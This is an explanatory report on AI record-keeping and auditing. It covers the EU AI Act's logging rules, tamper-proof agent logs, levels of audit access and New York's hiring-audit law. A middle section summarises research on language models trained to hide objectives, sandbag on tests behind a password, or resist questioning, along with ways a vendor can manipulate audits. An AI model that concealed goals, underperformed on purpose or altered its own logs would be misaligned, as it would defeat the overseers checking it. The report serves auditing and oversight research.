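| Part of the Act | Who has the duty | What they must do | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Vendor | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date | Ten years after release, under Article 18 |
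| Article 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| Article 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs it controls | Six months |
| Article 26 | Bank | Keep the logs it controls | Six months, with separate rules for banks |

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page requires documentation clear enough for authorities to assess whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which cover most of the lifecycle. They include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, how the vendor labelled and cleaned the data, any pre-trained systems from other companies, and later changes. The vendor must also include test logs and all test reports, including unfavorable ones, dated and signed by the people responsible. The annex does not expressly require records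 of rejected designs or of the system's retirement.

*Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a less specific rule for logging. Logs must help people identify risks and major modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database the system checked, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Such records would have made it easier to discover how police in Buenos Aires were misusing their system.

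The loan model's vendor has to work out which events are relevant. A log that omits the officer's part in a refusal could leave out the most important step. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight.

The retention periods also leave gaps. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, vendors must keep documentation for ten years (*Article 18*) and their logs for at least six months, though other laws can change the minimum for logs. A person who complains after eight months might find that the model's documentation exists but the record of the decision does not. Banks must also keep logs as part of their records under financial services law, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.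 The ten years run from release, not retirement, so a system in use for eleven years, as DUO's rules were, could outlast the duty to keep its documents.

None of these duties applies to the loan model yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them that July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

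Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so the vendor could keep selling its present model without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

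The amended Act also requires a vendor that builds a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of outside components about the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The agreement could help the vendor get notice of updates to a model it has built into its own. The requirement does not cover free, open-source components other than general-purpose models.

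### Australia's wider definition

*Statement 4* of Australia's standard for government agencies requires "end-to-end auditability", which it defines as the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes throughout the lifecycle. It suggests that logs record the system version and who changed the system, on what authority and why. An auditor could use those details to quickly find the team that connected the form to the loan model.

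Other parts of the standard require agencies to assess alternatives that do not use AI, test their logging and keep compliance records after shutting a system down. The standard therefore covers the beginning and end of the lifecycle more explicitly than Annex IV. But many of the details are optional, including whether to capture a system's inputs and outputs. An agency that chose not to capture them could miss an error like the one in the applicant's income. *Statement 4* also sets no minimum retention period, whereas the EU's rules set a definite one for companies.

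### Following an agent across its tools

An AI agent uses a language model to choose steps and carry them out with tools such as databases, browsers and email. Suppose the bank uses one to fetch credit files, read payslips, enter the figures into the loan model and write to applicants. A refusal could depend on dozens of steps in several companies' systems.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, recommends recording which tool the agent chose, the values it supplied, the result and the later steps that used the result. Knowing where the values came from is especially important because a legitimate tool can do harm if it receives bad data. If the agent misread a payslip, the loan model could work as intended and still refuse a qualified applicant.

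A list of steps in time order does not show which steps depended on earlier ones. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that reconstructs these dependencies from ordinary logs and displays them as a graph. The work is preliminary, and researchers still lack a set of correct answers for measuring the quality of the reconstructions. An auditor should therefore check the reconstructed dependencies before relying on them.

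Other proposals call for more detail in the original log. The software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* stores everything sent to the model before each call, along with changes to the agent's memory and files, so a researcher can see what information the agent had. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) records how many times the plan has changed since the user approved it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to record the plans an agent rejects and how retrieved information affects its decisions. Some of this would have to come from the model's written reasoning, which may omit factors that influenced those decisions. When several agents work together, the document makes the operator of the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping the records coherent across organisations.

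Agents' logs also need stronger protection, because an agent with access to files may be able to alter the record of its own actions. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the program that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has also called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

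### Cost, privacy and empty paperwork

Companies may doubt that keeping records is worth the work. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly provided more time. The EU acknowledged in the Omnibus that compliance had been more burdensome than expected. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, will be able to use a simplified documentation form.

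Storage for the loan model would cost little. At 2 kilobytes per log entry, 100,000 decisions take up 200 megabytes. Staff time costs more, but it is easier to write down a design choice when making it than to reconstruct it years later. An agent's logs can be much larger, especially if they include everything the model received at every step. Cost is therefore a better reason to choose records carefully than to do without the few that explained the March refusal.

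Privacy is a harder problem, since a log detailed enough to explain a loan decision will contain the applicant's financial information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that complete agent logs are valuable targets for attackers. *Clawed and Dangerous* suggests storing hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the originals. An auditor who obtains the applicant's form could then check it against the hash, but could not recover a lost form or rerun the decision from the hash alone.

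Plain hashes do not hide simple facts well either. Someone who stole the hash of a yearly income could hash every whole number up to 200,000 in less than a second on an ordinary computer and look for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it. It can also put only the hashes in the chain and keep the original data encrypted in a separate store, with strict limits on who may read them. It can then delete the data when it no longer needs them, without breaking the chain.

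Records can also describe a process that nobody follows. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation may produce documents to satisfy an auditor while its staff carry on as before. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer, stating when that person must intervene and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

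Auditors can also compare the paperwork with the logs. If the bank's policy requires an officer to review every refusal, but the log shows one officer confirming 300 in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, the auditor has good reason to doubt that the officer read the applications.

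## What an auditor must be able to see and test

A log can raise doubts about a loan officer, but an auditor who wants to check the model has to test it, look inside it or find out how the vendor built it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, separate these into different kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs to the system and see the outputs, for example by submitting invented loan applications and reading the scores.
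- White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. These include its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients, which measure how much a small change would alter the output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
- Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how people built the system and use it, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

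An auditor can have several kinds of access at once. Grey-box access is partial access to a model's internals. For instance, the auditor might see the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, but not the model's weights.

### Which questions each kind of access can settle

| Question about the loan model | Most useful access | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Would this applicant's score change if only her sex were different? | Black-box | Whether other applicants' scores would change |
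| Does any odd combination of facts produce an absurd score? | Black-box to find one, white-box to search more thoroughly | Whether there are others |
| Can the model infer ethnicity from a home address? | White-box | How much the inference affects decisions |
| Did the vendor delete self-employed borrowers from its data? | Outside-the-box | How much the deletion changed the scores |
| Did the vendor know of a fault before release? | Outside-the-box | Anything that staff never wrote down |

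*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. However, an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box tests can reveal faults without ruling out others. Casper and colleagues report that these tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

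With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to calculate which change to an input would most affect the output, instead of guessing. The auditor can also examine what the model infers about a person. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. A black-box tester can only look for flattery in conversations. But if a classifier cannot predict from the model's activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to test whether the loan model infers ethnicity from an address.

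White-box access helps more with some models than with others. An auditor can read the five-line points table directly, but methods for interpreting large neural networks are still imperfect. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

Neither kind of access reveals much about the vendor's conduct, so documents and data matter most for examining it. They can also help the auditor decide what to test. For example, an auditor who learned of the deleted loans would test the model on self-employed applicants first.

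### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers have tried to measure the value of access by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers trained a language model on made-up documents that described the flaws, then trained it to exploit them and to conceal that it was doing so.

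Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth had only black-box access and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, probed the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features a person may recognise.

The result supports deeper access, but only one team had to work without it, and that team may have differed in skill or luck. The other teams received both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The data also contained documents describing the planted flaws, and a company whose model learned a bad objective by accident might have no such documents.

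A black-box auditor had some chance of success. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that in the original experiment, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples, while asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on their own copy of the model, which they had trained to resist questioning. They found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the flaws, but they did not run a blind contest, so nobody knows whether auditors would have recognised what the feature meant.

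Deeper access helped much less in a contest to detect models that sandbag, or hide their true abilities during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by questioning the models, reading their answers and inspecting their activations. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

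The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the one the team had missed. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team still misjudged three of the five, which is slightly worse than guessing. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the contest with partners, notes that outside testers do not always have the training access this method requires.

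This contest also had only one team of auditors. Their opponents had trained the models to fool them, so the contest is a better guide to auditing a dishonest developer than to finding accidental faults.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) tested how well an AI agent could identify hidden behaviours in 56 models. Each model was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. The agent investigated the models with different tools and could make ten guesses per run. Using ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box one in which another AI model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue.

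White-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training in concealment. The agent sometimes followed false leads or failed to understand good evidence. For example, a tool found features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

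The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. The results still weaken the case for a simple rule that more access means better findings. Even the best black-box tool requires sending the model raw text without the usual chat format, which a public chat window doesn't allow.

### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose the auditor finds from the bank's records that it approved 50% of loan applicants in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. The impact ratio is the lower approval rate divided by the higher one, or 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. American hiring guidelines adopted in 1978 treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of possible discrimination, so this bank would be exactly at the threshold.

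If these rates come from a sample, chance affects them. A common formula for the 95% interval around the gap is:

gap ± 1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

Here p is a group's approval rate and n is the number of its members in the sample. If auditors repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap.

| Applicants per group | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the impact ratio |
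|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 to 24 points | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 6 to 14 points | 0.73 to 0.88 |

With 100 applicants per group, the auditor cannot rule out that the bank approves both groups at the same rate, or even favours group B. With 1,000, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the auditor still cannot say whether the true impact ratio is above or below 0.80. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many applicants.

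Limiting data or queries therefore limits what the auditor can conclude. A small bank may not have 1,000 recent applicants from each group, and even a large sample can include few people from a particular subgroup. If only 20 applicants are self-employed women and the bank approved half of them, the margin of error on their approval rate is about 22 percentage points either way.

A developer may limit how many queries auditors can run on a live model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that such caps can prevent statistically significant results. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that limited money and computing time also weaken the evidence by restricting how much auditors test.

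Auditors need especially large samples to detect rare faults. If an auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300 of every 100,000 applicants.

Black-box access partly gets around this problem, because the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the model always gives the same application the same score, each pair shows exactly how much sex changed the score in that case, but not how much it would change another applicant's score. No number of pairs would explain the gap in the bank's records, which could also come from differences in income or from loan officers overruling the score.

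### When the auditor sees a different system

These calculations assume that the auditor is testing the same system that real applicants face. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, but that guarantee depends on this assumption.

The assumption can fail by accident, for instance if the vendor gives the auditor a test copy with old settings. A company may also have a motive to mislead, because repairing an unfair model can cost much more than changing a few answers. Companies often know when an audit will happen and which queries come from the auditor.

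*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators' searches then made the advertising on Meta's services look cleaner than it was.

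Godinot and colleagues also prove how few answers a company might need to change to pass a test of approval rates:

minimum changes = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group in the test

Suppose the auditor tests the loan model on 1,000 applications from each group and permits a gap of 5 percentage points. If the true gap is 10 percentage points, the vendor could pass by changing (0.10 − 0.05) × 1,000 = 50 of the model's 2,000 answers. With only 100 applications from each group, the vendor could pass by changing 5 of 200.

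To catch this, the auditor can include some applications whose real scores are already known, perhaps because the model scored them in the ordinary course of business. If the vendor cannot recognise them, the chance of catching at least one false answer is about:

1 − (1 − share of answers changed)^(number of known applications)

The vendor changed 2.5% of its answers, so an auditor who tests 20 known applications has about a 40% chance of catching the change. Testing 100 raises that chance to about 92%.

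Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test as well. The vendor has to score a much larger set of applications, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to look up some of the scores without revealing which ones. To be confident of passing despite an unlucky selection, a dishonest vendor would need to change a larger share of its answers. In simulations on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it helped little when one group was very small. The theorem gives a number of changes that would be enough to pass reliably, but it does not prove that a vendor would fail with fewer.

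The auditor also needs information that the company does not control. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if all the auditor's evidence comes through one audit interface, the auditor cannot detect any manipulation that satisfies the fairness test. A second source of answers, even an imperfect one, makes detection possible.

The company must not know exactly what the auditor will compare its answers with. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who uses examples with known correct answers to judge whether a company's responses are plausible. A company that knows which responses the auditor would accept as plausible can always choose some that also look fair. If the examples are private, the company has to guess, and large changes to its answers are more likely to look suspicious.

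A company could also answer the auditor's queries honestly, then replace the model after the audit and repeat its earlier answers if the auditor returns. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling. They see this as a reason to give regulators more than black-box access.

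In the loan case, the bank's log could be the second source. The auditor could take past applications from the log, submit them to the vendor's audit interface and compare the scores with those in the log. This would work best if the vendor could not tell which applications the auditor had chosen, and if the log came from the bank's own computers. All of these methods also need an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that cheats by secretly working with the auditor, and notes that proving a calculation is correct does not show that the auditor entered the model's real answers.

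### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in what they can rule out, so readers need to know how much to rely on each one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Main access | Rough length and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says | Black-box tests of several versions, with safety filters on or off, answer probabilities and some internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
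| AAL-2, moderate | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring and any internal decision | Several years; several million dollars a year |
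| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can find obvious dangers in one system, but it cannot detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they received is the one in use, which should expose careless work and selective reporting. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where even a small secret training run would matter, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

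At the higher levels, auditors also examine more of the company. An auditor could correctly find that a company's main chatbot is safe and still miss a riskier model that only its staff use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

In January 2026, they judged that only AAL-1 was feasible. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. Their estimates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 were much less certain and depended on large investments. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They also recommend that the companies closest to the lead move to AAL-2 in the near term, and that some help test methods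 for the higher levels.

The scheme shows what an auditor has not checked, which a simple pass or fail would hide. But its levels describe what auditors should be able to do, and nobody has shown that they can do all of it. For example, AAL-2 auditors are supposed to use a model's internals to investigate sandbagging. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, the team could inspect activations and still misjudged four of the five models. An AAL-2 report that found no sandbagging would therefore be weak evidence that there was none.

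Charnock and colleagues offer a simpler guide to how much access to give before a release. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for an even larger jump or when the release decision depends on the result. A company may not know how large the jump is until someone has tested the model thoroughly, so starting with more access would be safer when in doubt.

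### Objections to deep access

Developers' most serious objection is security. Charnock and colleagues accept that an outsider who can see a model's answer probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. Someone who can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse the model or leak ways around the safeguards. An auditor who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

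Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can limit auditors to the information each one needs, give them temporary accounts, record what they do and bind them with confidentiality agreements. A developer can also let auditors run white-box tests through a controlled interface or in a secure room, so that the weights never leave its computers. Casper and colleagues point out that other industries already manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to take knowledge to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

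These safeguards reduce the risk but do not remove it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some calculations on a model's weights could let an auditor reconstruct them, even through an interface that never releases the weights. They propose letting a developer challenge a particular request and having someone else decide whether it is too dangerous. This is better than refusing all white-box access, since many useful tests reveal far less.

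Audits take staff time as well as money. The engineers who could set up safe access may be busy, or the company may have nobody with the right experience. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that the parties don't negotiate every audit from scratch, and appointing one person to deal with the auditors. A small vendor of loan models would still find a $300,000 fee much harder to afford than a leading AI company would, but the vendor's model is far simpler, so its audit should need less work.

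The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But longer audits can delay a release, and the developer may change the model before the audit ends, leaving the auditor with results for an outdated version. Auditors with access to earlier versions could prepare their tests in advance, though they would still have to run the important ones on the final model.

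Developers also have strong reasons to limit access unless the law requires it, Casper and colleagues argue, because an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits. They cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act, in which the company claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Google's point about the limits of code is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights, the training data or the results of failed tests.

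More access can help the developer too. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors with more time and information are less likely to exaggerate a model's dangers, and white-box tests can help engineers find the cause of a fault. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence.

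## Who audits, by what standards, and what follows from the findings

An audit with full access can still be worthless if the auditor depends on the company for future work, the criteria are so loose that any system meets them, or the company is free to ignore the findings. New York City and the European Union have required audits long enough to show how these problems arise in practice.

### Internal audit before release

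In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describe a method for internal audits. A dedicated team of employees works through five stages while the system is still in development. The team's criteria include the company's own ethical principles, because a system can work reliably and still do harm.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
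|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part, and interview them | List of people involved, map of the system, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's records and note any gaps | Checklist, model card, description of the data |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the worst risks | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
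| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | Final risk analysis, plan for fixing faults, design history, audit report |

During the mapping stage, the auditors start a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering. They list the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each failure, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity. For the loan model, one entry might be the confusion of monthly and yearly income that led to the March refusal. Such mistakes are easy to make when two companies build the parts, so the auditors would test the connection between the parts early. The bank could then have fixed the error in January, before it affected anyone.

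Raji and colleagues work through audits of two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors find that it may fail people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling, so they suggest retraining it on more varied faces and asking users for permission. The other product screens reports of child abuse. A missed case may lead to a child's death and a false alarm may separate a family, so the audit may lead the company to stall or cancel the project.

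Internal auditors can examine training data and early versions of a model, which outsiders rarely see. If a record is missing, they can sometimes make the product team write it. They can also leave documents for external auditors to use.

However, they share an interest with the company they are auditing, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. The method also doesn't settle how large a difference is acceptable if, for example, the loan model makes more mistakes about women than about men. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, but AI auditors often have no agreed equivalent. The company should at least choose its limit before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the model already meets.

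### What an external audit adds

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal audits cannot give the public enough assurance. They point out that it would be farcical for a company to refuse an outside audit of its accounts because it had already checked them itself. They also warn of "safety-washing", or using an audit to look safe without becoming safer.

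An external auditor has no career inside the company to protect and can report to people outside it. But external audits often happen after release, when the system may already have harmed someone, and the auditors may see only its outputs. Internal and external audits therefore work best together, with external auditors checking both the system and the internal audit.

Manheim and colleagues suggest that external auditors work alongside a company's engineers under confidentiality agreements. They want the agreements to be public, so that readers know what the auditor is not allowed to disclose. An auditor negotiating for a contract may be unable to insist on publication, which is a good reason to make it a general rule.

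### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor hired by the bank may be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year. It could do this without lying, by examining only the safest part of the system, accepting the bank's own definition of fairness or describing a serious fault as a minor one.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with the Act, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. This creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that auditors assess are also their clients. In the first round, FTI Consulting was more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients. Some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties that the European Commission was already investigating. According to Albert (2025),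 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X then hired a different auditor, BDO, instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. Other auditors could see that a critical firm had lost its client, although the change does not show that BDO was lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a field experiment on a way to make audits more truthful. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

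The researchers changed several things together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one helped. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than repeating an audit of a large AI company. Still, a financial regulator could copy the arrangement for loan models by charging lenders a levy, choosing auditors from an approved list and repeating a sample of their tests.

Other remedies would help but change less, because the company would still be the auditor's customer. A law could bar auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit, or require a company to publish its reasons for replacing its auditor.

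New York's hiring law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still hires them. Assigning auditors at random would be harder there because the market is small. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) identified only 11 auditors behind 44 published reports, and the three busiest had produced more than half of them.

### What the company has to put in place

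An audit can improve a system only if someone at the company has to deal with the results. At the bank, a named manager should be responsible for the whole loan model, including the vendor's parts, so that the bank and the vendor cannot just blame each other. Raji and colleagues recommend recording who contributed to each part of a project, which also tells auditors whom to question.

The model's auditors need several kinds of knowledge. A statistician may notice that the model refuses many self-employed applicants but not know that the law treats some of those refusals as discrimination, while a lawyer may know the law but miss a sampling error.

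Auditors also need the authority to stop a release. Manheim and colleagues note that human spaceflight programmes have given more junior decision-makers the power to veto a plan when they see a problem. Without it, the bank could go ahead with the launch even after auditors warned that the income field was wrong.

Finally, the company should have to fix each fault the audit finds by a set date or explain why it will not. The DSA imposes a similar duty. As Google explains in its reply to its second audit, an auditor whose opinion is negative, or positive with comments, should recommend improvements and, where appropriate, a timetable. The company then publishes a report on what it has done, which readers can compare with the next audit to see whether it kept its promises.

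Owotogbe and colleagues asked whether people who work with AI agree with requirements like these. They studied robustness, a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A robust loan model, for example, would still predict repayment reasonably well in a recession.

One review screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. These include setting out who is responsible for decisions about risk, having independent auditors carry out reviews, bringing together a mix of skills and keeping a list of unresolved problems. Each of 128 researchers and practitioners rated every requirement on a five-point scale, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents pointed out a gap concerning models, data and services from outside suppliers, and a 44th requirement was added to address it.

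The survey shows broad support, but from a select group. The researchers invited 1,720 people they found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and about 8% replied. Agreeing that auditors should check data for errors is also easy when nobody has to pay for the work. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether the requirements make real audits more effective.

### New York's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

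The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group or, if the tool gives scores, how often people in each group score above the median. The main result is an impact ratio, calculated like the one for the bank's approvals. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

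In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and have different duties. Some employers may have had no such tool, and others may have sent notices by email or posted their reports where the students did not find them.

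Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others were required to. The law also gives employers a reason to stay silent. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but publishing a poor ratio could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case.

The audits that employers did publish have serious weaknesses. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits published by early November 2024. Finding them took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the 0.80 threshold.

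Even the better ratios may be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter:

selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

Here "selected" and "applicants" count the known members of one group, and "missing" counts people whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 400 ÷ 1,200, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool instead selected them all, the women's rate would be 50% and the ratio would be 1.

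Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the impact ratios they examined could be below 0.80, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the known ones. An audit with many missing applicants therefore cannot support a confident claim that a tool is fair.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers, which can hide discrimination. Suppose one employer's tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another's selects 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.67. Together they select 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), the city's guidance does not distinguish between combined ratios and those for individual positions, and its worked example appears to merge all the data.

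When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated applicant scores, which reveal nothing about how a tool treats people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* attributes such uneven work partly to the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

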